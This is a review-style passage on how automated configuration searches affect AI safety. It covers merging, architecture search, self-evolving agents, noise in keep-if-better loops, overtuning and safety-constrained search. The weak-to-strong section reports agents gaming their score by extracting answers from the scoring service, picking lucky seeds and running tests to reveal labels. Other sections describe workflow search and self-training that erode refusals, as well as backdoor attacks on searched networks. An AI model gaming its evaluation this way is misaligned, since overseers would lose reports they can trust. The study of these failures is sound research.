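Scores on a second safety test, WMDP, hardly changed. It measures hazardous knowledge, so lower scores are safer. The instruct model scored 56.4, the base model 56.2, and the mixtures between 57.2 and 58.8. Hu and colleagues argue that merging adds no new risk, because a mixture is at least as safe as the base model, which anyone can already download. Their figures don't fully support this, since most of the Qwen2.5 mixtures scored slightly worse than the base model on both tests. And a company deciding what to release would compare the mixture with the instruct model it would otherwise use.

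Merging can also affect safety properties differently when both source models had safety training. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of a small Gemma model, one to grade the harmfulness of medical prompts on a four-level scale and the other to refuse jailbreak attempts. They then merged the copies in equal shares with four standard methods, without a search.

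The merged models refused 81% to 85% of attacks, close to the refusal model's 88.0%. But accuracy at grading harm fell from 77.0% to at most 12.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing. A search that measured safety only by refusal rate would score these merges as successes.

The refusal model had trained on about 29 times as much data, and its weights had moved four to five times as far from the original in each layer, so its changes dominated the merge. When the researchers retrained it on an equal amount of data, three of the four merging methods still failed to preserve harm grading. The fourth produced a model that kept a little of this ability, with 20.0% accuracy, but refused only 29.2% of attacks. Choudhary and colleagues tested only one small model and merged only in equal shares, so a search over the shares might find a better balance.

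A single set of merging weights may not suit every request either. In *Evolutionary Soups*, Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026) argue that the best weights differ between safe and risky prompts, even for a user who wants the same balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. They therefore evolve small networks that set the weights separately for each prompt and each layer.

*When Skills Meet Safety* (2026), however, cites earlier studies in which merging improved safety. It also tests merged models with adaptive attacks, which adjust to the model they target. Hammoud and colleagues used a fixed list of prompts instead, so their percentages may overstate safety against a determined attacker. A survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), recommends adversarial tests for merged models alongside ordinary benchmarks.

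### Searches over network designs

An earlier study, *On the Security Risks of AutoML* (Pang, Xi and colleagues, 2021), compared ten image classifiers, each designed by a different architecture-search method, with seven well-known human designs, such as ResNet and DenseNet. The researchers trained all 17 networks in the same way on three sets of small images: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet32. The searched networks were often more accurate. On ImageNet32, for example, the best searched network reached 76.8% and the best human design 73.9%.

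They were also generally more vulnerable to five kinds of attack.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Result for searched networks |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Makes tiny changes to an image so that the network misclassifies it | On CIFAR-10, over 90% success for the easiest wrong label and over 75% for the hardest |
| Poisoning | Adds wrong labels to the training data | On CIFAR-100 with 20% wrong labels, accuracy fell by 4 points more than for human designs |
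| Backdoor | Alters the network so that a hidden pattern triggers a chosen label | On CIFAR-10, close to 100% success on most networks, with under 3 points of normal accuracy lost |
| Copying | Trains an imitation on the network's answers | Imitations matched the original more closely |
| Membership inference | Works out whether an image was in the training data | On CIFAR-100, the attack worked better than on human designs, where it was close to guessing |

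The searched networks also tended to fail on the same images. In one evasion test with 1,000 images, more than 300 fooled seven of the searched networks, while fewer than ten fooled seven of the human-designed networks. This suggests that the searched networks were weak for a shared reason. The gap between the two groups narrowed as the researchers allowed larger changes to the images, because strong enough attacks defeated nearly every network.

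Pang and colleagues think the cause is that many searches score candidates before training finishes, because fully training every candidate would take too much computation. DARTS, one of the ten methods, adjusts a candidate's weights by only one step before scoring its design. Early scoring favours designs that learn quickly over designs that perform best after full training. For example, network A might reach 85% accuracy after five epochs and 94% after full training, while network B reaches 78% and then 95%. A search that stops training after five epochs would keep A and discard B.

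Networks that learn quickly tend to have a smooth loss surface, where the error changes gradually as the weights change. The slope at one point is then a good guide to the surrounding area, so gradient descent can make rapid progress. The slopes from different training examples also agree more closely. Before training, the disagreement between these slopes was more than a hundred times smaller in the searched networks than in the human designs.

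An attacker can also use this smoothness. In a standard evasion attack, the attacker calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the error, changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error, and repeats. On a smooth surface, these steps reliably lead to a wrong answer. Pang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, smoothness with respect to the weights implies smoothness with respect to the input image. Smoothness may also explain the poisoning results, since a network that fits its training data easily will also fit the wrong labels.

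This would be a side effect of selection, independent of the attacks. Because the searches measured accuracy early, they also selected for speed. Other searches that score models early, such as autoresearch and population-based training, could have the same bias. However, Pang and colleagues tested only image classifiers, so it is unclear whether early scoring also affects how readily a language model refuses harmful requests.

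### Selection or the search space?

The study doesn't isolate the effect of evolutionary search. Only one of the ten methods was evolutionary, the aging evolution that Real and colleagues used to find AmoebaNet. Most of the others used gradients to choose the design as well as to train the weights. All ten methods built networks by repeating a small unit, called a cell, made from similar building blocks, while most human designs had a different structure. The searched networks might therefore be vulnerable because of the building blocks rather than how the search chose among them.

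The tenth method helps to separate these explanations because it picked a network at random from the search space, without selecting for performance. In the backdoor and membership tests, this network did not follow the pattern that the other searched networks shared. If the search space were the whole problem, it should have been as vulnerable as they were. Pang and colleagues take this difference as a sign that the designs that searches tend to select are to blame.

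That is reasonable evidence for an effect of selection, but it depends on very few random designs. A stronger test would be to train dozens of random networks from the same space and check whether those with the best early scores are the easiest to attack. Running the same search with both short and full training would test whether early scoring is the cause.

Pang and colleagues' tests of possible remedies give some further support to their explanation. Fast-learning designs often have shallow, wide cells and many skip connections, which pass information past intermediate steps. Pang and colleagues made the cells of the DARTS design deeper and replaced the skip connections with ordinary operations. On CIFAR-10, these changes lowered the success of evasion attacks from 100% to 82.0% for the easiest wrong label and from 86.7% to 65.6% for the hardest. Backdoor success fell from 99.9% to 84.2%.

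After the changes, the new design lost more accuracy when the training data contained wrong labels, so protecting against one attack weakened protection against another. A search can also produce deeper designs by training each candidate for longer before scoring it, but this takes more computing time. Adversarial training, which adds manipulated images to the training data, worked about as well for some searched networks as for human designs but less well for others. A study by Devaguptapu and colleagues from about the same time also found searched networks more vulnerable to evasion.

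### "Self-evolving" language models

Some recent studies report large losses of safety in "self-evolving" language models. Such a model typically writes its own practice problems, tries to solve them, and trains on the results. Despite the name, this usually isn't evolutionary search, because there is no population of models and gradients update a single model's weights at every step.

In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) measured how ignoring safety affects refusals. They trained three small chat models with two self-evolution methods for 500 steps and tested them on 520 harmful requests. Refusal rates fell from 96–99% to about 70–75%, with most of the drop in the first 200 steps. Qwen3-4B, for example, fell from 99.0% to 69.9% with one of the methods. When the researchers continued training a Gemma model for 5,000 steps, its refusal rate fell to 61.2%.

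Liu and colleagues state that their framework applies only to methods that update weights with gradients. Gradient updates are the inner process of the nested optimisation and don't select between configurations, so the results don't show what an outer search would do.

500 steps of any training could push a model out of the safety basin that Kim and colleagues describe, so the loss of safety may not come from optimising for better reasoning. Penalising changes to the small part of the model most responsible for refusals kept refusal rates above 95%, with almost the same gains in capability.

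The results are still relevant to a configuration search that uses this kind of training. If every candidate refuses less often as it trains, choosing the best reasoner can't prevent the decline, and it could favour recipes with more training. Testing this would require measuring refusals across many recipes, such as those Si and colleagues searched, and comparing the best-scoring recipe with the average.

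Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found a similar decline in models that trained on their own data, and also studied agents whose weights stayed fixed. One coding agent, based on Qwen3-Coder-480B, summarised strategies from earlier software tasks and consulted them in later ones. After three rounds, its refusal rate for harmful programming requests had fallen from 99.4% to 54.4%. Telling the agent to treat these memories only as references raised the rate to 66.9%. Gradient updates can't have caused this drop, but the agent was accumulating advice rather than selecting between configurations.

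Another of their experiments is much closer to a configuration search. It used AFlow, a program that searches for good workflows, which are the sequences of steps an agent follows to call a language model and combine its answers. AFlow uses a tree search, trying variations on earlier workflows and returning to the promising ones. It scored each workflow by its performance on ordinary programming problems, and the language model, Qwen2.5-72B, never changed. Like a merging weight, a workflow determines how a system is assembled rather than how it is trained.

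After 20 rounds, Shao and colleagues tested the best workflow on requests for harmful code. Refusals fell from 36.3% with the original workflow, a single call to the model, to 5.6% with the best one. The attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

The winning workflow, which looked harmless, generated three answers independently and then had the model combine or choose between them. In one case, it chose an answer with working code for malicious communication over one that merely printed messages to simulate it. Preferring the more complete answer is useful for ordinary programming but makes answers to harmful requests more dangerous, so this preference plausibly explains both the better score and the loss of safety. Adding an instruction to consider safety when choosing an answer raised the refusal rate only to 13.1%. These results come from one search with one model, so the effect could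 be much larger or smaller elsewhere.

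## When is the winning configuration not really better?

A search returns the configuration with the best measured score, which is not always the best configuration. Scores vary from run to run, so the winner may have scored highest by chance. It may also suit the validation examples better than new ones, or score well because of a flaw in the scoring procedure. These mistakes matter for safety because a change that does nothing for performance can still alter how the model behaves.

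### The winner's curse

If a developer trains the same configuration twice with different random seeds, the two models get slightly different scores. Suppose the validation error varies between reruns with a standard deviation of 0.001, and a search tries 100 configurations that are all equally good. The best of 100 random draws is typically about 2.5 standard deviations better than average, so the winner's error seems to be 0.0025 lower than average. If the developer retrains the winner with a new seed, that advantage will disappear on average. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize.

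Configurations usually do differ in quality, and then only part of the winner's lead is luck. Let τ be the standard deviation of true quality across configurations, and σ the standard deviation of the noise. If both follow a bell curve, the share of the lead that we can expect to be real is

τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The table applies this to the best of 100 configurations when σ is 0.001.

| Standard deviation of true quality | Winner's apparent lead over the average | Expected real lead |
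|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0025 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.0035 | 0.0018 |
| 0.003 | 0.0079 | 0.0071 |

The winner's curse does little harm early in a search, when some configurations are much better than others. It gets worse later, when the candidates are small variations on a configuration that already works well.

### A lucky seed in autoresearch

Karpathy's autoresearch loop keeps an edit whenever the validation error falls, so it can keep a change that helped only by chance. In a Hacker News discussion started by the user simonpure in March 2026, a commenter pointed out that the last "kept improvement" in the project's plot was a change of random seed from 42 to 137. No seed is better than another in general, so 137 had only given that version of the script a lucky run. In a later overnight session, the new seed didn't help, and neither did a learning-rate warm-up that had seemed to help before.

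In *AUTOSCIENTISTS*, Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) measured the noise in the same training problem by rerunning five configurations with new seeds. They estimated a standard deviation of about 0.0007 bits per byte. With that much noise, the best of 100 runs of the same script would look about 0.0018 better than average. The later overnight session lowered the error by 0.0282, about 40 times the standard deviation, so luck can't explain the overall gain, though it could easily explain some of the small steps.

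How often a keep-if-better rule accepts a useless change depends on what the rule compares. If it runs the old and new versions once each and requires no minimum margin, a change with no effect wins half the time. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (Zanolini and Le, 2026) tested this with an edit that only renamed a variable, and the rule accepted it in 8 of 20 trials.

Autoresearch instead compares each new run with the stored score of the current best, which is harder to beat by luck. If no edit has any effect, the second run has a 1 in 2 chance of setting a new record, the third 1 in 3, and so on. The expected number of false improvements from 100 useless edits is then

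1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/101 ≈ 4.2

If all 700 edits were useless, about 6 would still be expected to look like improvements by chance. Karpathy's agent found 20 improvements in 700 experiments, so some of them were probably real. The larger model's faster training also suggests this.

A stored score can also lead to the opposite mistake, rejecting a configuration that is really better. Suppose the current best was chosen on a run that scored 2.5 standard deviations above its true average. A new configuration whose true average is one standard deviation higher must then score at least 1.5 standard deviations above that average to win, which happens only about 7% of the time. Gao and colleagues call the underlying problem "champion pollution", because every later experiment builds on the false winner and is compared with its inflated score.

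*PACE* (2026) studied the same problem in AI agents that revise themselves. Agents that kept every apparent improvement made 13.3 to 20.7 changes per run. A check that removed the randomness from their answers classed 72% to 100% of these changes as false improvements. With any of three kinds of statistical test, the agents made fewer than one change per run.

The false changes lowered the smallest agent's accuracy on held-out tasks by 4.9 ± 3.0 points, while the agent with 3 billion parameters had no net loss. In this experiment, the paper's own test kept accuracy from falling but did not raise it above its starting level.

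### Separating gains from noise

AutoScientists, the system that Gao and colleagues built, uses several AI agents to run a search like autoresearch, but it makes borderline winners prove themselves. It compares a candidate's lead over the current best, Δ, with the noise σ:

- If Δ is more than 2σ, the candidate becomes the new best.
- If Δ is positive but no more than 2σ, the system trains the candidate again with a second seed and accepts it only if both runs beat the current best.
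- If Δ is zero or negative, the system rejects the candidate.

The system estimates the noise as it goes and spends no experiments on measuring it in advance. It starts with a cautious default. Each time it reruns a borderline candidate, it records the difference d between the two scores. Once it has three such pairs, it calculates

σ = √[(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / 2n]

and after five pairs it stops updating the figure. Five pairs give only a rough estimate, typically off by around 30%.

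The rule is also less strict than it looks. Suppose the current best's true quality is known exactly, and a candidate is only equally good. About 2% of such candidates clear the 2σ bar by luck. Another 48% land in the borderline band, and half of those pass the second run, so the system accepts about 26% in total. Simply keeping any candidate that scores higher would accept 50%. Both figures would be lower in a real search, because the current best's score is usually inflated by luck.

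In one comparison, AutoScientists and autoresearch started from the same well-tuned script, with an error of 0.9777. AutoScientists accepted seven improvements in 93 experiments and reached 0.9730, while autoresearch found none in 100. The total gain is nearly seven times the noise, although one of the seven accepted changes was just a recalibration of the starting script's score. Gao and colleagues attribute the gain to the wider range of ideas their agents tried. They did not test AutoScientists without its noise rule, so it is unclear how much the rule contributed.

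Other projects use stricter tests for improvement. The system in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) measures how much results vary between random seeds before it counts any improvement as real, then reruns the winner on new seeds. It also returns each changed setting to its default, one at a time, and measures again, which can reveal useless changes that were adopted alongside useful ones.

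Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs in which 18 AI models tried to train a small language model to a validation error of 3.28 in as few steps as possible. To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe on eight fixed seeds and get an average error below 3.27859. A recipe that only just met the 3.28 target would pass by luck about once in a thousand attempts. Fixing the seeds stops an agent from picking lucky ones, but an agent that submits many recipes could still find one that happens to suit those eight.

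The noise estimate in the agents' instructions was slightly too large. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself, and these runs were concentrated among the best results. Measuring noise may not have caused the better results, since stronger models may be better at everything. But Prime Intellect also found that weaker models abandoned whole lines of research after one bad seed, while stronger ones tested borderline results on three seeds and retested old ideas when the recipe changed. Ignoring noise therefore leads a search to discard good configurations as well as accept useless ones.

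### When tuning makes the model worse

Rerunning configurations with new seeds can't expose every false winner, because the reruns normally use the same validation examples. A configuration that happens to suit those examples will score well every time. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their search used one fixed validation set throughout, so its final score is not an independent test.

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, studied how often selecting on validation scores leads a search to choose a worse model. They distinguish overtuning from cases where the winner's validation score only overstates its performance, which does no harm if the winner is still the best choice. Overtuning is more serious because the search replaces one configuration with another that has a better validation score but a worse true error.

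Suppose the first configuration has a true error of 20%. During the search, the leader's true error falls to 15%, but the final winner's is 16%. The search has lost one of the five percentage points it had gained, a relative overtuning of 0.2. If the final winner's true error were 21%, the relative overtuning would be 1.2. Any value above 1 means the developer would have done better to keep the first configuration.

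Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven public collections of tuning results, which recorded both validation and test performance. Most of the models worked on tabular data. The searches were random or used fixed grids, which the researchers replayed in random order. They set aside the 38.5% of runs where the possible gain in test performance was close to zero, because relative overtuning is unstable in those cases.

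Of the remaining runs, about 60% showed no overtuning and another 10% lost less than a tenth of the possible gain. But about 10% ended with a configuration worse than the default or the first one tried. One collection had almost no overtuning, while in two others it affected more than half the runs and was severe in more than 15%.

One collection of 14,400 random searches, each with 500 configurations, on ten classification problems allowed a closer look at the causes of overtuning. Longer searches were more likely to overtune, although the effect levelled off. A simple linear model was the least vulnerable of the four model types tested.

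The odds of overtuning were about 47% lower with 5,000 examples than with 500. Repeated cross-validation also helped. In five-fold cross-validation, the program splits the data into five parts, trains five times with a different part held back each time, and averages the results. Doing this five times with new splits lowered the odds by about 38% compared with using a single validation set, but it takes 25 training runs per configuration, which is rarely practical for a large language model.

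Other remedies helped less. Stopping the search early reduced overtuning only slightly, but the researchers could test this only with cross-validation, where the problem was already mild. Drawing new validation splits during the search made overtuning slightly more common overall, but it clearly helped in searches that used a single validation split and scored models on how well they ranked positive cases above negative ones. Bayesian optimisation overtuned slightly more often than random search, but by smaller amounts. The study didn't test evolutionary methods. They also select on noisy validation scores, so they should face the same risk, but these results don't show how large it would be.

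### Equal scores, different behaviour

Several configurations can tie even when their scores are measured perfectly. D'Amour and colleagues call this problem underspecification, and their 2020 experiments provide some of the clearest measurements of how much equally accurate models can differ.

Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, changing only the random seed. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary test images. They then tested the copies on corrupted versions of the same images and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings.

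| Test | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated images | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Low contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The spread in accuracy was more than 20 times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. If the accuracies followed a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 copies would be about 11 points apart on pixelated images. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images also did little to predict its accuracy on corrupted ones, and none of the measured correlations was clearly different from zero. For robustness, choosing the copy with the best ordinary score would therefore be close to choosing at random.

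Models first trained on a much larger set of images were more accurate but had the same problem. Across 30 of them, the standard deviation in accuracy was 0.1 points on ordinary images and 1.9 points on low-contrast ones.

Models intended for medical use showed the same pattern. Ten versions of a system that detects diabetic eye disease differed more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. Ten versions of a skin-condition classifier differed in accuracy on one group of darker skin types by more than sampling error would easily explain, though D'Amour and colleagues describe that result as exploratory.

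Models that judged the similarity of sentences all agreed closely with human ratings. But some linked professions to men or women in proportion to actual employment figures, while others did so much more weakly.

Configurations that tie on the score can still differ in safety. The simplest example is the seed change in autoresearch, from 42 to 137, which brought no lasting gain in the score but produced a different model. In a larger system, such a change might alter which requests the model refuses. Each useless change that a search accepts therefore adds to the random drift in properties the score leaves out. Requiring more evidence before accepting a change slows this drift, even though the test measures only performance.

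### Gaining score without solving the task

In the cases discussed so far, the winning configuration looked better only by chance. A capable search can also exploit weaknesses in the scoring procedure. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes how this happened in an Anthropic project where AI agents worked on an alignment problem.

The problem was how to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. It stands in for a future in which people must supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score was the "performance gap recovered":

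PGR = (result − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

For example, suppose the weak model is 60% accurate and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels. If a new method brings the strong model to 75%, it has recovered three quarters of the gap and scores 0.75.

Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel for five days, totaling 800 hours and costing about $18,000. They proposed methods, ran the training and sent predictions to a separate scoring service, which returned the performance gap recovered (PGR). On a task of predicting which chatbot answer people prefer, their best method reached a PGR of 0.97. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23.

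The agents also found several ways to raise the score that had nothing to do with learning from a weak supervisor:

- On mathematics problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often the correct one. On programming problems, they grouped solutions by the model that had probably written them and worked out which groups were more often right.
- They tried many seeds and kept the best. In the most extreme case, an agent used the luckiest model to train the next generation and repeated the process, in effect an evolutionary search that selected for luck.
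- They extracted correct answers from the scoring service. Each question had only two possible answers, so an agent could change one prediction, submit again and see whether the score rose. The agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about.
- They wrote and ran tests on the programming solutions, which revealed the correct labels without using either model.

The researchers had tried to make the tasks hard to exploit, but none of them had predicted these tricks. When they patched the environment, the agents found new ones.

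Limiting how often agents could consult the scoring service suppressed the tricks only when the limit was about 10 submissions over hundreds of hours of work. A limit that low also leaves agents that search honestly with very little to learn from. At any practical limit, the agents used their submissions more carefully and the same tricks reappeared, probably because many of them need very little feedback. Once an agent has a baseline score, one more submission is enough to reveal an answer, and running tests on a programming solution takes no submissions.

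Some of the 0.97 reflected a real improvement. The researchers had chosen the chat task for the main search because it was the hardest to exploit, and the best method also worked on the mathematics and programming tasks. A second method worked on mathematics but not on programming. When the researchers tried another of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, it gained 0.5 points, within the noise. They suspect that they had not drawn out the model's knowledge well enough, so this trial doesn't settle whether the method works at that scale.

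Each task had a second test set that was harder or came from a different source, but the shortcuts for mathematics and programming worked on those sets too. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing discoveries on entirely new datasets.

### Which failures need an agent that edits code?

A plain search over numeric settings can produce every failure that comes from chance. It can also exploit a weakness in the scoring, but only if one of its settings controls that weakness.

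| Failure | Search over numeric settings | Agent that edits code |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaking a lucky run for an improvement | Yes | Yes |
| Overtuning to the validation set | Yes | Yes |
| Choosing a less safe model from a tie | Yes | Yes |
| Picking a lucky seed | Yes, if the seed varies between trials | Yes |
| Favouring a shortcut in the data | Yes, if some settings make models rely on it more | Yes, and it can build a method around the shortcut |
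| Extracting answers from the scoring service | No | Yes, if it controls individual predictions |
| Running tests to obtain the labels, or tampering with the scoring | No | Yes, if it has the access |

The seed is the borderline case. A numeric search selects lucky seeds, even if nobody intends it, whenever it gives each trial a new seed and returns the winning model itself. Something similar can happen even when the scoring has no randomness. Zanolini and Le describe a public contest in circuit design, ECDSA.Fail, in which the test inputs depended on the submitted file. Contestants could keep changing a number in the file that had no effect on the circuit until they got easy test inputs. Of 400 accepted entries, 19 were rerolls of this kind. An evolutionary search would do the same if that number were one of its settings. Zanolini and Le recommend drawing the test inputs only after a contestant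 has submitted the design.

Numeric searches can also favour shortcuts. For example, a search might choose a setting that makes a skin-cancer model rely more on doctors' ink marks. Scoring models before training finishes can favour designs that learn quickly, and Pang and colleagues suspect this happened in architecture searches. In both cases, the search program doesn't need to understand the weakness it exploits.

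A search can't extract an answer by adjusting a learning rate, because it has to change one prediction while holding the others fixed. Reading ahead in the test text, as some proposals did in the experiments by Si and colleagues, also requires changing the model's code. A reviewer can inspect the code behind such exploits. But if a numeric search picks a lucky or unsafe winner, its learning rate and batch size will look ordinary, and only further tests of the model can reveal the problem.

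## How can safety be built into the search?

A developer can build safety into a search in four ways: add it to the score, set a limit on harm, look for the best trade-offs between performance and safety, or allow only settings that earlier tests found to be safe. These methods can lead to different winners from the same candidates. Hammoud and colleagues added safety to the score in their merging experiment.

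Six invented configurations illustrate this. The harmful-response rate is the share of 500 harmful requests that the model answers.

| Configuration | Accuracy | Harmful-response rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 15% |
| B | 83% | 6% |
| C | 81% | 5% |
| D | 80% | 9% |
| E | 78% | 2% |
| F | 84% | 18% |

A search scored on accuracy alone ties A and F, so it could return F, the most harmful of the six.

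### Adding safety to the score

The simplest design is a weighted sum, which subtracts a penalty for harm:

score = accuracy − w × harmful-response rate

The weight w is how many points of accuracy the developer would give up to lower the harmful-response rate by one point. A wins if w is below 1/9, B wins if w is between 1/9 and 1.25, and E wins if w is above 1.25.

No weight w makes C the best choice. C is 2 points less accurate than B and only 1 point less harmful, so it beats B only if w is above 2. It is 3 points more accurate than E but also 3 points more harmful, so it beats E only if w is below 1.

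A weighted sum can't select C because B or E always scores higher. A system that sent three quarters of its requests to B and the rest to E would have a harmful-response rate of 5%, the same as C's, but an accuracy of 81.75%, compared with C's 81%. Its score would therefore be 0.75 points higher than C's, whatever the weight. Since that score is an average of B's and E's scores, at least one of them must beat C by 0.75 points or more. On a graph of accuracy against harm, C lies below the straight line between B and E, so a weighted sum can't select it, although it is on the curve of best trade-offs.

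Other formulas can select C. The Chebyshev method calculates how far each configuration falls short of the best value on each measure, and counts only the larger shortfall. C is 3 points below the best accuracy and 3 points above the lowest harmful-response rate, so its larger shortfall is 3. The larger shortfall is 4 for B, 6 for E and 13 for A, so with equal weights the method selects C.

Cruz and colleagues used a weighted sum in their fairness-aware searches because the best trade-offs in their data mostly formed a convex curve. Even then, a weighted sum lets a large enough gain in performance offset any amount of harm. With w at 0.5, B scores 80. A new configuration with 91% accuracy and a harmful-response rate of 20% would score 81 and replace it.

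### Setting a limit on harm

A hard limit rules out that exchange. If the developer accepts a harmful-response rate of at most 5%, only C and E qualify, and C is the more accurate of the two.

An evolutionary search also has to rank the configurations that break the limit, because an early generation may contain no others. The traditional method adds a penalty for each violation, but the right size of penalty is hard to find. In *An Efficient Constraint Handling Method for Genetic Algorithms*, Deb (1998) tested several sizes on a standard engineering problem, designing a cheap welded beam, with 50 runs for each. With a small penalty, 13 runs never found a design that met all the limits. With larger penalties, every run found one, but most ended with a design that cost over 50% more than the best known, because the first acceptable design had too large an advantage and took over the population.

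Deb replaced the penalty weight with three rules for comparing two candidates:

- If only one candidate meets the limit, it wins.
- If both meet the limit, the one that performs better wins.
- If neither meets the limit, the one with the smaller violation wins.

The rules need no weight because they never trade performance against violation. The search can also apply them by minimising a single number. This number is a configuration's error if the configuration is within the limit, and otherwise the size of its violation added to the worst error among configurations within the limit. In the example, that worst error is E's 22%.

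| Configuration | Calculation | Value to minimise |
|---|---|---|
| C | Error of 19 | 19 |
| E | Error of 22 | 22 |
| B | 22 + 1 point over the limit | 23 |
| D | 22 + 4 points over | 26 |
| A | 22 + 10 points over | 32 |
| F | 22 + 13 points over | 35 |

B ranks below E, although it is 5 points more accurate and only 1 point over the limit. The rules also don't reward being safer than the limit requires, so C ranks above E even though it gives more than twice as many harmful answers.

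A sharp limit also needs a precise test. If the limit is 5% and the test has 500 prompts, a model with a true harmful-response rate of 6% has about a one in five chance of passing by giving 25 or fewer harmful answers.

### Searching for the best trade-offs

A Pareto search doesn't require choosing a weight or a limit in advance. One configuration dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. A dominates F because they are equally accurate and A is less harmful. B and C dominate D. No configuration dominates A, B, C or E, so these four form the Pareto front.

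The best-known evolutionary method of this kind is NSGA-II, which Deb, Pratap and colleagues (2002) introduced in *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm*. Suppose its population has three places, and that the six configurations are three parents and their three children. One generation then works as follows:

1. The program pools parents and children, so that a good parent can survive.
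2. It counts how many configurations dominate each one. A, B, C and E have a count of zero and form the first front.
3. It sets these four aside and repeats the count. D and F now have a count of zero and form the second front.
4. It fills the next generation one front at a time. The first front has four members for three places, so the program has to drop one.
5. It calculates each member's crowding distance, which is larger for configurations with few close neighbours, and drops the member with the smallest.
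6. It picks parents from the survivors by tournaments of two. The configuration in the better front wins, and crowding distance breaks ties. Crossover and mutation then produce three new children.

To calculate the crowding distance, the program sorts the front by each measure. The configurations at the two ends, here A and E, get an infinite distance, so they come first in line for a place. For the others, the program takes the gap between the two neighbours on each measure, divides it by the full range and adds the results:

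B: (84 − 81)/6 + (15 − 5)/13 = 0.50 + 0.77 = 1.27

C: (83 − 78)/6 + (6 − 2)/13 = 0.83 + 0.31 = 1.14

The program therefore keeps A, B and E and drops C, the configuration a developer would choose under a 5% limit. A larger population would have room for all four, but crowding distance would still spread configurations along the front regardless of whether the developer could use them. A, for example, stays despite a harmful-response rate of 15%. Deb and colleagues also describe a version of NSGA-II that takes limits into account, which avoids giving places to models that nobody would release.

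After the search, someone still has to choose a configuration from the Pareto front. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) runs a search for each of several weights on fairness and keeps the undominated results. It then discards any whose error exceeds the accuracy-only winner's by more than a set tolerance, and picks from the rest the one with the most similar score distributions for men and women. In the six-configuration example, this rule with a tolerance of 3 points of accuracy would pick C from the full Pareto front. But trying different weights only ever produces A, B and E, so the method would return B.

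### Restricting the search space

The fourth design keeps the score unchanged and removes risky settings from the search. Suppose A and F were the only configurations with a learning rate above 0.0001, and the developer had excluded such rates because earlier tests linked them to harmful answers. A search for accuracy alone would then return B without running any safety tests.

This takes little compute, but it guarantees little. B still exceeds a 5% limit, and the search would not detect a harmful combination of permitted settings. The effect of one setting can depend on the others. In experiments by Guan and colleagues, a low learning rate protected a safe model but preserved the defects of an unsafe one. Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, found that the loss functions and optimisers with the best trade-offs in face recognition differed between network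 designs.

A badly chosen restriction can also remove the safer models. In *Fair Bayesian Optimization*, Perrone, Donini and colleagues (2020) identified the setting that most affected fairness in each of four kinds of model. It was usually one that controls how closely the model fits its training data. When they fixed that setting at the software's default, fewer configurations were fair. Restrictions should therefore be based on evidence about safety, not just on convention.

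### Fairer models at a small cost

The best evidence that these designs work comes from research on fairness, though most of the searches were not evolutionary. The bank-fraud study by Cruz and colleagues used data on more than 500,000 applications over six months. The goal was to catch as much fraud as possible while wrongly flagging less than 5% of honest applicants. The fairness measure was the lowest false positive rate among age groups divided by the highest, so 100% means equal rates.

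The researchers ran each method 15 times with the same computing budget. One method, Hyperband, trains many configurations on a small part of the data, then repeatedly drops the worst and trains the rest on more data. The table shows results on test data that the searches had not used.

| Search method | What the search scored | Fraud caught | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperband | Performance only | 68.4% | 35.2% |
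| Hyperband | Both, equal weights | 52.6% | 81.3% |
| Hyperband | Both, adjusting weights | 64.0% | 74.2% |
| TPE | Performance only | 68.5% | 33.7% |
| TPE | Both, equal weights | 59.2% | 80.0% |
| Random search | Performance only | 68.1% | 45.0% |
| Random search | Both, equal weights | 62.6% | 68.6% |

The adjusting version resets the weight on performance, α, as the search proceeds:

α = 0.5 + 0.5 × (average fairness − average performance)

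If the configurations tried so far average 0.3 on fairness and 0.6 on performance, α falls to 0.35, which gives fairness more weight in the search. The models chosen this way scored 111% higher on fairness than those chosen by ordinary Hyperband and caught 6% less fraud. On average, they would approve 411 more accounts a month for honest older applicants. When fairness and performance had equal weights, the chosen models caught 23% less fraud than ordinary Hyperband's, so the loss in fraud detection depended heavily on the weight.

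Perrone and colleagues used a hard limit instead. Their Bayesian search multiplies the expected improvement from a configuration x by the estimated probability that its unfairness c(x) stays within the limit ε:

EI(x) × P(c(x) ≤ ε)

A search can scale the credit it gives a promising configuration by the chance that the configuration meets a set limit, so a 10% chance earns a tenth of the credit. In a test on predicting who has a high income, the limit allowed a gap of at most 5 percentage points between men and women in the share of positive predictions. This search reached a good fair model five times faster than random search. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation could get stuck among accurate but unfair models and return nothing acceptable. Two Pareto searches found a better overall set of trade-offs between accuracy and fairness, but spent too few trials on the ones that met the limit.

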